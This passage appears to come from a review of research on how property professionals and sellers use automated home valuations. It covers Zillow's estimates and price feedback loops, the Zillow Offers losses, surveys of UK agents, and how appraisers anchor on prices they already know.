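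The professionals had reservations about the gradual adjustments. Each step describes a home that doesn't exist, such as the first comparable with a smaller living area but everything else unchanged. One professional liked having these hypothetical homes as extra reference points when real sales were scarce. Another objected that they have no market prices and that building one adjustment on another could increase the uncertainty.

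The second view is safer because every intermediate price comes from the same model. Ten such steps contain no more market evidence than the one real sale they start from. A valuer who counted the intermediate prices as additional comparables would be treating the model's assumptions as independent confirmation of its price.

The most useful comment for catching bad prices came from a professional who said that a large adjustment makes a comparable questionable, because it suggests that the two homes are not similar enough. Software could apply that rule before the sale by flagging any home whose comparables all need large adjustments. It would catch a bad estimate for the converted chapel more reliably than one for the flat with an anxious seller.

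The interviews are weaker evidence on whether professionals would reject a bad price. One of the five interviewees explained that adjustment rules can be complex and opaque, and that valuers use them without deriving them. These valuers may accept a model's adjustments just as readily. Like the agents in Tucson, they may also underestimate how much a number influences them.

### What an error range would need to show

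A range of likely prices can show a valuer how much weight to give the model's price more directly than an explanation can. In the earlier example of an expert with a 12% error, the best weight on a model with a 9% error was 0.70. If the model's typical error on a particular home is 20% instead, the best weight falls to 0.18.

If the suggested price is €400,000 and its errors follow a bell curve, a range with a 90% chance of containing the sale price would run from about €340,000 to €460,000 for the first home, and from about €270,000 to €530,000 for the second. An expert who still gave the suggested price a weight of 0.70 for the second home would have a typical error of 15.5%, which is worse than working alone. Reducing the weight to 0.18 would lower the typical error to 11.4%.

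An error range can help people catch a bad estimate only if it varies from home to home. The Vienna experts were told of a 15% margin that applied to every flat, so it gave them no reason to trust one price less than another. The location-based ranges calculated for Oslo would be more useful, if valuers responded to them in roughly the right way.

People respond to how certain a system appears. *OmniMechanism Design* cites a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which changing an AI system's displayed confidence altered people's later judgements. In simulations based on that study's data, the best single adjustment to the displayed confidence raised accuracy only slightly, from 76.8% to 77.6% on questions about art and from 72.2% to 73.3% on questions about sarcasm. Both tasks had only two possible answers.

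Someone who sees several comparables may also use them to estimate an error range. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for a price range they were 90% confident contained the true price. The spread of the comparables' adjusted prices predicted the width of these ranges far better than the type of display did. One student said that small differences between the adjusted prices made him more confident.

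This confidence was partly justified. People with gradual adjustments gave narrower ranges, and those ranges also scored better on a measure that penalises a range for being narrow and wrong. However, participants earned a bonus only if their range contained the true value and stayed within a width limit, which may have encouraged some to give narrower ranges than they believed were right.

The spread can also be badly misleading. Suppose a flat has serious damp that the model has no data on, and three nearby flats without damp come to €390,000, €400,000 and €410,000 after adjustment. The close agreement shows only that the model treats the three flats consistently, even though it makes €400,000 look safe. If the damp lowers the sale price to €330,000, all three figures are at least 18% too high.

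When Zhang and colleagues gave the software more comparable sales, its estimates became more accurate, but the gap between the lowest and highest adjusted prices grew, because an additional sale can widen that gap but can't narrow it. A valuer who read the gap as the model's margin of error would trust the price less as it became more reliable.

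## What agents, appraisers and sellers do with automated values in practice

In the experiments, researchers decided who saw a model's price and when. In practice, agents choose whether to consult one, and American owners and buyers can look one up online. Surveys, sales records and company accounts cover far more homes than any experiment on professionals, and the prices have real financial consequences. But these sources rarely show how a professional would have valued a home without the model, so it is harder to tell whether the model helped.

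### What 250 British agents said

Alto, which sells software to estate agents, surveyed 250 agents who use its platform. According to Property Reporter's *AI property valuations fail to reflect true value, say most estate agents* (2025), 78% of them rely heavily on automated valuation models when pricing homes, although 73% do not fully trust them. Nearly 40% say they may rely on AI tools too much.

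Other trade outlets report the first figure differently. Mortgage Soup's *Estate agents warn AI valuation tools are undervaluing UK homes* says that 78% of agents use the models, not that they rely heavily on them. The Negotiator's *Agents are anti-AI when it comes to property valuations* says that almost two in five rely heavily on them. The safest reading is that most of these agents use a model and a large minority rely heavily on it.

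Many agents also change the price AI suggests. According to Property Reporter, 28% regularly adjust it by between £10,001 and £20,000, and 10% adjust it by more than £20,000. Most agents (77%) think AI sometimes misses important features such as recent renovations or the home's condition, and about a quarter mentioned loft conversions. Adding the value of a loft conversion makes sense if the model has no record of it. But about a quarter of agents also mentioned crime rates, which some models already include.

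These answers show that agents do not simply copy the model, but not that their changes make valuations more accurate, because nobody compared the prices with later sales. Suppose a model prices a house at £300,000 and the agent adds £15,000. The change helps only if the house sells for more than £307,500. If it sells for £305,000, the agent has doubled the error from £5,000 to £10,000.

In the survey, 87% of agents also said the models fail to capture a home's true worth, and journalists covering it treat this as evidence that the models undervalue homes. If the models priced homes too low by a steady amount, a supplier could detect the error by comparing a few hundred estimates with sale prices and correct it by raising every estimate.

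Agents also have an incentive to raise a price because owners like high valuations. News on the Block's *Agents warn sellers against chasing highest valuation* (2026) describes a survey for the company GetAgent in which 95% of agents reported seeing competitors give unrealistic valuations to win business, though agents may judge their rivals harshly. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) points out that an agent may instead undervalue a home to avoid a long search for buyers. An agent who departs from the model's price may therefore be acting on knowledge of the home or only on self-interest.

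### Agents and a model in Oslo

Birkeland, D'Silva and colleagues (2021), in *The Predictability of House Prices*, did have sale prices. They tested their model on 1,979 homes sold in Oslo in the first quarter of 2018. Its median error was 5.4%, and it valued more than 96% of the homes within 20% of the sale price. A median does not reflect how large the worst errors are, so this figure is not comparable with the Vienna model's average error of 14%.

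An earlier thesis on the same model, *Developing and Evaluating an Automated Valuation Model for Residential Real Estate*, describes the model's accuracy as comparable to local agents'. Birkeland and colleagues report that the model did worse than people when the market was stable.

The main objection is that an agent's recorded figure is an asking price, which may differ from the price the agent expects. For example, an agent who expects a flat to sell for 5.2 million kroner might advertise it at 5 million to attract bidders. If it sells for 5.2 million, the recorded error is almost 4%, even though the agent predicted the price exactly. Bidding is likely to push prices further above the asking price in a rising market. That alone could make agents look less accurate in such periods and explain why they beat the model only in stable ones.

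The agents may also have used automated values themselves. According to the Norwegian banking group SpareBank 1, the company Eiendomsverdi offers them to estate agents as well as banks. If the Oslo agents used them, the study compared one model with people who had consulted another. In any case, the agents set their prices without seeing the estimates from Birkeland and colleagues' model, so the comparison can't show whether they would have rejected its mistakes.

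### How sellers respond to Zillow's estimates

The American property website Zillow publishes a value estimate, called a Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) measured how much these estimates affect prices. The researchers collected data on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Their main sample contained 38,491 homes listed for sale.

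A home's size and location affect both its Zillow estimate and its list price, so the correlation between the two is weak evidence that estimates influence sellers. Fu and colleagues therefore used changes in the estimate that had nothing to do with the home, which occurred when Zillow updated its algorithm in April, June and October 2019.

Suppose an update increases the amount that the algorithm adds for a second bathroom. Estimates for two-bathroom homes rise overnight, although the homes haven't changed, and estimates for one-bathroom homes stay the same. If sellers of two-bathroom homes then start asking more relative to other sellers, the new estimates are probably the reason. Fu and colleagues applied this idea to many features at once. They predicted each home's estimate from its features before and after every update, and used only the predicted changes to measure the effect on prices.

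The table gives the effect of a 1% rise in the estimate. The right-hand column uses only homes from about a month before to a month after an update.

| Outcome | Main sample | Close to an update |
|---|---|---|
| List price | +0.73% | +0.58% |
| Sale price, for a given list price | +0.08% | +0.10% |

The main result implies that a 5% higher estimate would raise the list price of a $400,000 home by about $14,700. This assumes that sellers and buyers did not change how they valued the same features when Zillow changed its algorithm. If Zillow had started adding more for gardens just as buyers began to pay more for them, list prices would have risen anyway. The right-hand column is more convincing because tastes have less time to change within a month, and it still shows a large response.

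The effect on sale prices is less certain. The estimate comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require owners to disclose sale prices. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.16%. The estimate was also smaller and statistically weaker when based on the October update alone.

The 0.08% leaves out the estimate's effect on the list price, because it compares homes with the same list price. Malik and Manzoor also used algorithm updates and found that raising the visible estimate by $10,000 raises the expected sale price by about $1,500. The increase would be closer to $7,000 if every increase in the list price carried through to the sale, but buyers can refuse to pay an inflated price.

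Sellers usually set the list price with an agent, and it is unclear from the data which of them wanted to follow Zillow. The list-price response of 0.58 to 0.73 therefore does not measure how much experts rely on the estimate. It is also an average over all homes, so some agents could have talked their clients out of the worst estimates even if the average is high. As a weight of advice, the response would be high, above the pull of 0.46 in the Polish survey and close to the ideal weight of 0.70 for a good model in the averaging example.

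### Why one mistake fades

Zillow's algorithm also responds to the market, updating a home's estimate when the owner sets a list price and again after the sale. The new prices then affect the estimates for similar homes. Malik and Manzoor found that when a home sells for $10,000 more, the estimates for about 25 similar homes rise by $2,000 or more. An estimate that is too high could therefore raise a list price, which would raise the next estimate, and so on through the neighbourhood.

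Fu and colleagues simulated this process with 10,000 similar homes that would each sell for 100 without any influence from Zillow. After 20 weeks they added an error that raised the estimates by 20% on average. List and sale prices jumped, then returned to their old level after about 60 weeks.

The error died out because people passed on only part of it at each step. If each round of listing and selling passes on 70% of an error, 20% becomes 14%, then 9.8%, then 6.9%, and less than 1% remains after nine rounds. Averaging also helped. The simulated algorithm valued each unsold home from the average price of the others, so one seller's mistake had little effect, and mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out. An error that affects the whole market at once takes longer to fade because there is nothing to cancel it.

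The researchers used the start of the Covid-19 pandemic to test whether feedback makes price shocks persist. They took homes that were already for sale when the American president declared an emergency in March 2020, and measured which postal areas then had unexpectedly high or low sale prices compared with list prices. If feedback made these shocks persist, the differences between areas should have lasted, but they disappeared within a few months.

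This is good evidence against a lasting spiral, but weaker evidence for the explanation. Some areas would have had unusual prices that spring only because a few odd sales coincided, and those gaps would have closed even without Zillow.

### Why confidence could still grow

Malik and Manzoor agree that individual mistakes fade, and their theory does not predict price bubbles. They worry that the algorithm can appear more accurate than it is. Zillow shows a range around each estimate, based on how far past estimates were from sale prices. If buyers and sellers follow the estimates, sale prices move closer to them and the measured errors shrink, even though the algorithm has learned nothing new about the homes.

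Suppose an estimate would typically be off by 10% if nobody saw it. If sale prices then move 15% of the way towards the estimates, the measured error falls to about 8.5%. Zillow would then show a narrower range, which might persuade people to follow the estimates 20% of the way, and the measured error would fall to about 8%. In Malik and Manzoor's model, this continues until sale prices equal the estimates and neither has any connection with what buyers would otherwise have paid.

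That extreme result depends on people trusting the displayed range without correcting for their own influence on it. Malik and Manzoor calculate that fully rational buyers and sellers would reduce the problem but not remove it. But their measurement of 15% is far below complete reliance, and sellers also learn from other signals, such as a lack of visitors.

Malik and Manzoor also describe a change Zillow made in June 2021. Over the next three months, the average error of its estimates fell from 4.4% to 3.4%, yet the displayed range widened from 22.7% to 24.7%. One explanation is that Zillow had been overconfident and corrected itself. They acknowledge that the change makes overconfidence plausible but doesn't confirm their theory.

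### Testing a model against prices it has influenced

Earlier sections judged valuations against the sale price, treating it as an imperfect but independent standard. It is not fully independent if buyers and sellers have seen the model's estimate. Suppose a home would sell for $400,000 if no estimate existed. A website estimates $340,000, while a valuer who has been inside correctly says $400,000. The table shows how accurate each would appear.

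| Movement of the sale price towards the estimate | Sale price | Model's measured error | Valuer's measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | 15.0% | 0% |
| 15% of the way | $391,000 | 13.0% | 2.3% |
| 70% of the way | $358,000 | 5.0% | 11.7% |

The distortion is small at the 15% that Malik and Manzoor measured. But if the sale price moves more than halfway toward the automated estimate, a valuer who rightly rejected that estimate will look less accurate than the model. A study of real sales could then wrongly suggest that experts should not have challenged the estimate.

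In March 2022, Zillow reported that its estimates had a median error of 6.9% for off-market homes and 1.9% for homes on the market. Much of that difference probably comes from the list price, which the algorithm can use once a home is for sale. The 1.9% therefore partly reflects the judgement of sellers and their agents. A fair comparison between agent and model would use the estimate from before the listing.

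In the Vienna experiment, the flats had sold before the experts valued them, so the suggestions could not have changed the sale prices. A trial on homes about to go on sale would be more realistic, but the suggestions could then affect the prices. An agent who followed a low suggestion might advertise the home at that price and sell it quickly to the first bidder. The assisted estimate would look accurate because it matched the sale price, even though the owner had lost money.

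### Who benefits from a published estimate

Estimates can help people without being perfectly accurate. Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market* summarises a 2025 study of more than 4,000 Pittsburgh homes listed between February and October 2019. The researchers, who again included Fu, mathematically modelled how uncertain buyers and sellers behave, and used the model to compare the market with and without Zillow's estimates.

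By one calculation, automated estimates raised sellers' profits by 4.2% on average and buyers' surplus (the difference between what a home is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays) by 5.4%. Both sides can gain because a seller who is surer of the home's value can wait for a buyer who really wants it.

| Neighbourhood | Gain in sellers' profits | Gain in buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Nearly 5% | 8.3% |
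| Middle | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Rich | 4.0% | 6.0% |

Poor neighbourhoods gained most from Zillow's estimates, even though the estimates tend to be less accurate there. People in those areas were less certain about prices to begin with, so they learned more even from a rougher estimate, as the averaging formula would predict.

The researchers calculated these gains from a model of the market rather than by comparing sellers who saw an estimate with sellers who did not. They also assumed that the estimates were unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average). That assumption excludes the harm that British agents complained of, in which a valuation model undervalues a whole type of area. The market model had no bidding wars and let buyers consider only one home at a time.

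### What went wrong when Zillow bought homes

Zillow also bought homes from owners for cash, renovated them and resold them through Zillow Offers, a business it started in 2018. It announced in November 2021 that it would close the business. The reports show people overruling Zillow's algorithm as well as being overruled by it, though some accounts treat the failure as proof that a company should not let an algorithm overrule property experts.

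Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter of 2021 because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold only 3,032. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought, or roughly 8% of the average price of the homes sold.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the failure of its home-buying business on "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". Forecasting is harder than the valuations studied in the rest of this literature. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* explains that Zillow had to predict prices six months or more ahead. Zillow could offer what a home was worth that day and still lose money if the market cooled during the renovation. The market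 did cool in 2021. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures showing that annual growth in the number of sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 fell from 48% in May to about 3%.

At first, a team of property experts at Zillow's Seattle headquarters vetted the algorithms' offers, according to BloombergQuint. Under Barton, the company reduced this vetting so that it could send offers faster. By the spring of 2021, its models had underestimated how fast prices were rising, so its offers were too low and owners turned them down. The opposite problem, offers that were too high, later closed the business.

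Investors who sued Zillow allege that its managers then raised offers above the algorithm's prices. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarises their complaint in *Jaeger v. Zillow* (2024). They say Zillow originally based its offers on an algorithm and input from specialist pricing analysts, but that under Project Ketchup, a programme to catch up with competitors, purchasing managers added up to 7% to the algorithm's price. The court let most of the investors' claims proceed in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022) and allowed them to sue as a group in 2024, but neither decision settled whether the allegations were true.

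Anonymous employees also described the push for volume. Inman (2021) quotes one in California who said that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, although executives had wanted 50% to 60%. A high acceptance rate can be a sign that a buyer is paying too much.

Blake (2021) describes a two-bedroom home in Fountain Hills, Arizona, which an agent had listed at $342,000. After 25 days without a buyer, the agent was advising the owner to consider lowering the price. Zillow then offered $406,000, about 19% more than the asking price. An expert who checked the listing would have had good reason to question the offer.

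Experts with more time and authority would plausibly have stopped some bad purchases. But no report includes the prices the analysts would have chosen, so nobody can calculate how much their judgement would have saved. If the investors are right, people also made the losses worse by raising the model's prices to meet a target. An extra 7% is close to the 8% write-down, but managers may not have added the full amount to every home, and the slowing market would have caused losses too.

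### When the other side chooses which prices to accept

Zillow could have lost money even with an unbiased model. Knight, who leads work on AI and data at the surveyors' body RICS, suggests that the model may have been accurate overall, but that owners tended to sell Zillow the homes it overvalued. Suppose Zillow makes offers on ten homes worth $400,000 each, bidding $40,000 too low on five and $40,000 too high on the other five. Its average error is zero, but if only the owners with high offers accept, Zillow overpays by 10% on every home it buys.

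Owners know about problems such as a leaking roof or noisy neighbours, so their choice of which offers to accept costs the buyer even more. To protect itself, a company would need to offer less than its best estimate, or use people who can find what the owner has left out. Adding a percentage to every offer increases the company's exposure to these losses.

Estate agents can create the same effect in ordinary sales. If an owner asks three honest agents for a valuation and hires the one who gives the highest, the winner will usually be the agent with the largest upward error. An agent who starts from a model's price and often adds £15,000 will win more business than one who adds nothing, whether or not the additions are right.

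### Appraisers who know the agreed price

American appraisers usually see the price in the purchase contract before valuing a home. Mortgage records therefore offer some evidence of how appraisers treat a number they already have, although this number does not come from a model. *The Architecture of Trust* (Teikari, Jarrell and colleagues, 2025) reviews research by Fannie Mae, a large American mortgage company, which found that knowing the contract price led an additional 23% of properties to be appraised at or above that price, compared with what unbiased models would predict.

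An appraiser is sometimes right to follow the contract price, because a real buyer has agreed to pay it. But the lender hires the appraiser to check whether that buyer is paying too much. Fannie Mae found somewhat higher default rates on mortgages where the appraisal exactly equalled the contract price, which suggests that some appraisers approved prices they should have questioned.

Appraisers may question a model's price more readily than a contract price, since no buyer, seller or agent is waiting for them to confirm it. But a lender that supplies the model's price may seem to expect them to agree. The contract-price records do not separate the effect of anchoring from that of pressure to close a sale, so they do not show whether appraisers would question a model's price more readily.

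Teikari and colleagues also describe a study by Eriksen and others (2019) that is relevant to what appraisers could add to a model. It covered 8,531 homes that two different appraisers had valued an average of 82 days apart. The two gave the home the same condition rating only 32.3% of the time and the same design quality rating only 26.2% of the time. In a quarter of cases, their measurements of the living area differed by more than 100 square feet.

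A property's condition is one of the main reasons for departing from a model's price. If two appraisers often rate the same property's condition differently, a correction based on one person's visit is less reliable than it seems. The ratings have six levels, so many disagreements may be between neighbouring grades. An appraiser who finds a collapsed ceiling is still right to ignore a model that has no record of it, but small adjustments for "slightly better than average" condition deserve less trust.

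### Professional judgement as a requirement

RICS requires valuers to apply professional judgement to a model's output. This makes a person responsible for the figure, but a valuer could still approve each price after only a brief look.

In a non-binding commentary, Knight argues that property professionals should work with a model's developers throughout its life and keep testing it against real outcomes. He also warns that people who override an algorithm can introduce their own errors and biases. The allegations about Zillow's managers are an example, since the managers were allowed to change the price and had a target that rewarded them for raising it.

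Firms could check whether valuations become more accurate when their valuers override the model. For each home, they would record the valuer's first estimate, the model's price, the final valuation and any later sale price. After a few hundred sales, they could see whether large changes to the model's price had usually reduced the error, and which valuers' changes had helped. They would need to include homes where the valuer kept the model's price, because a list of overrides would not show the bad prices that valuers accepted.

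In some mortgage lending, there may be no valuer to challenge the automated value. PwC's *AVM Benchmarking Survey* (2026) found that British lenders are moving towards wider use of automated values for homes, though from a low and uneven starting point. When a lender uses the model's figure unchanged, an expert can catch a mistake only if the lender has a way to identify, before making the loan, that the home needs a person to look at it.
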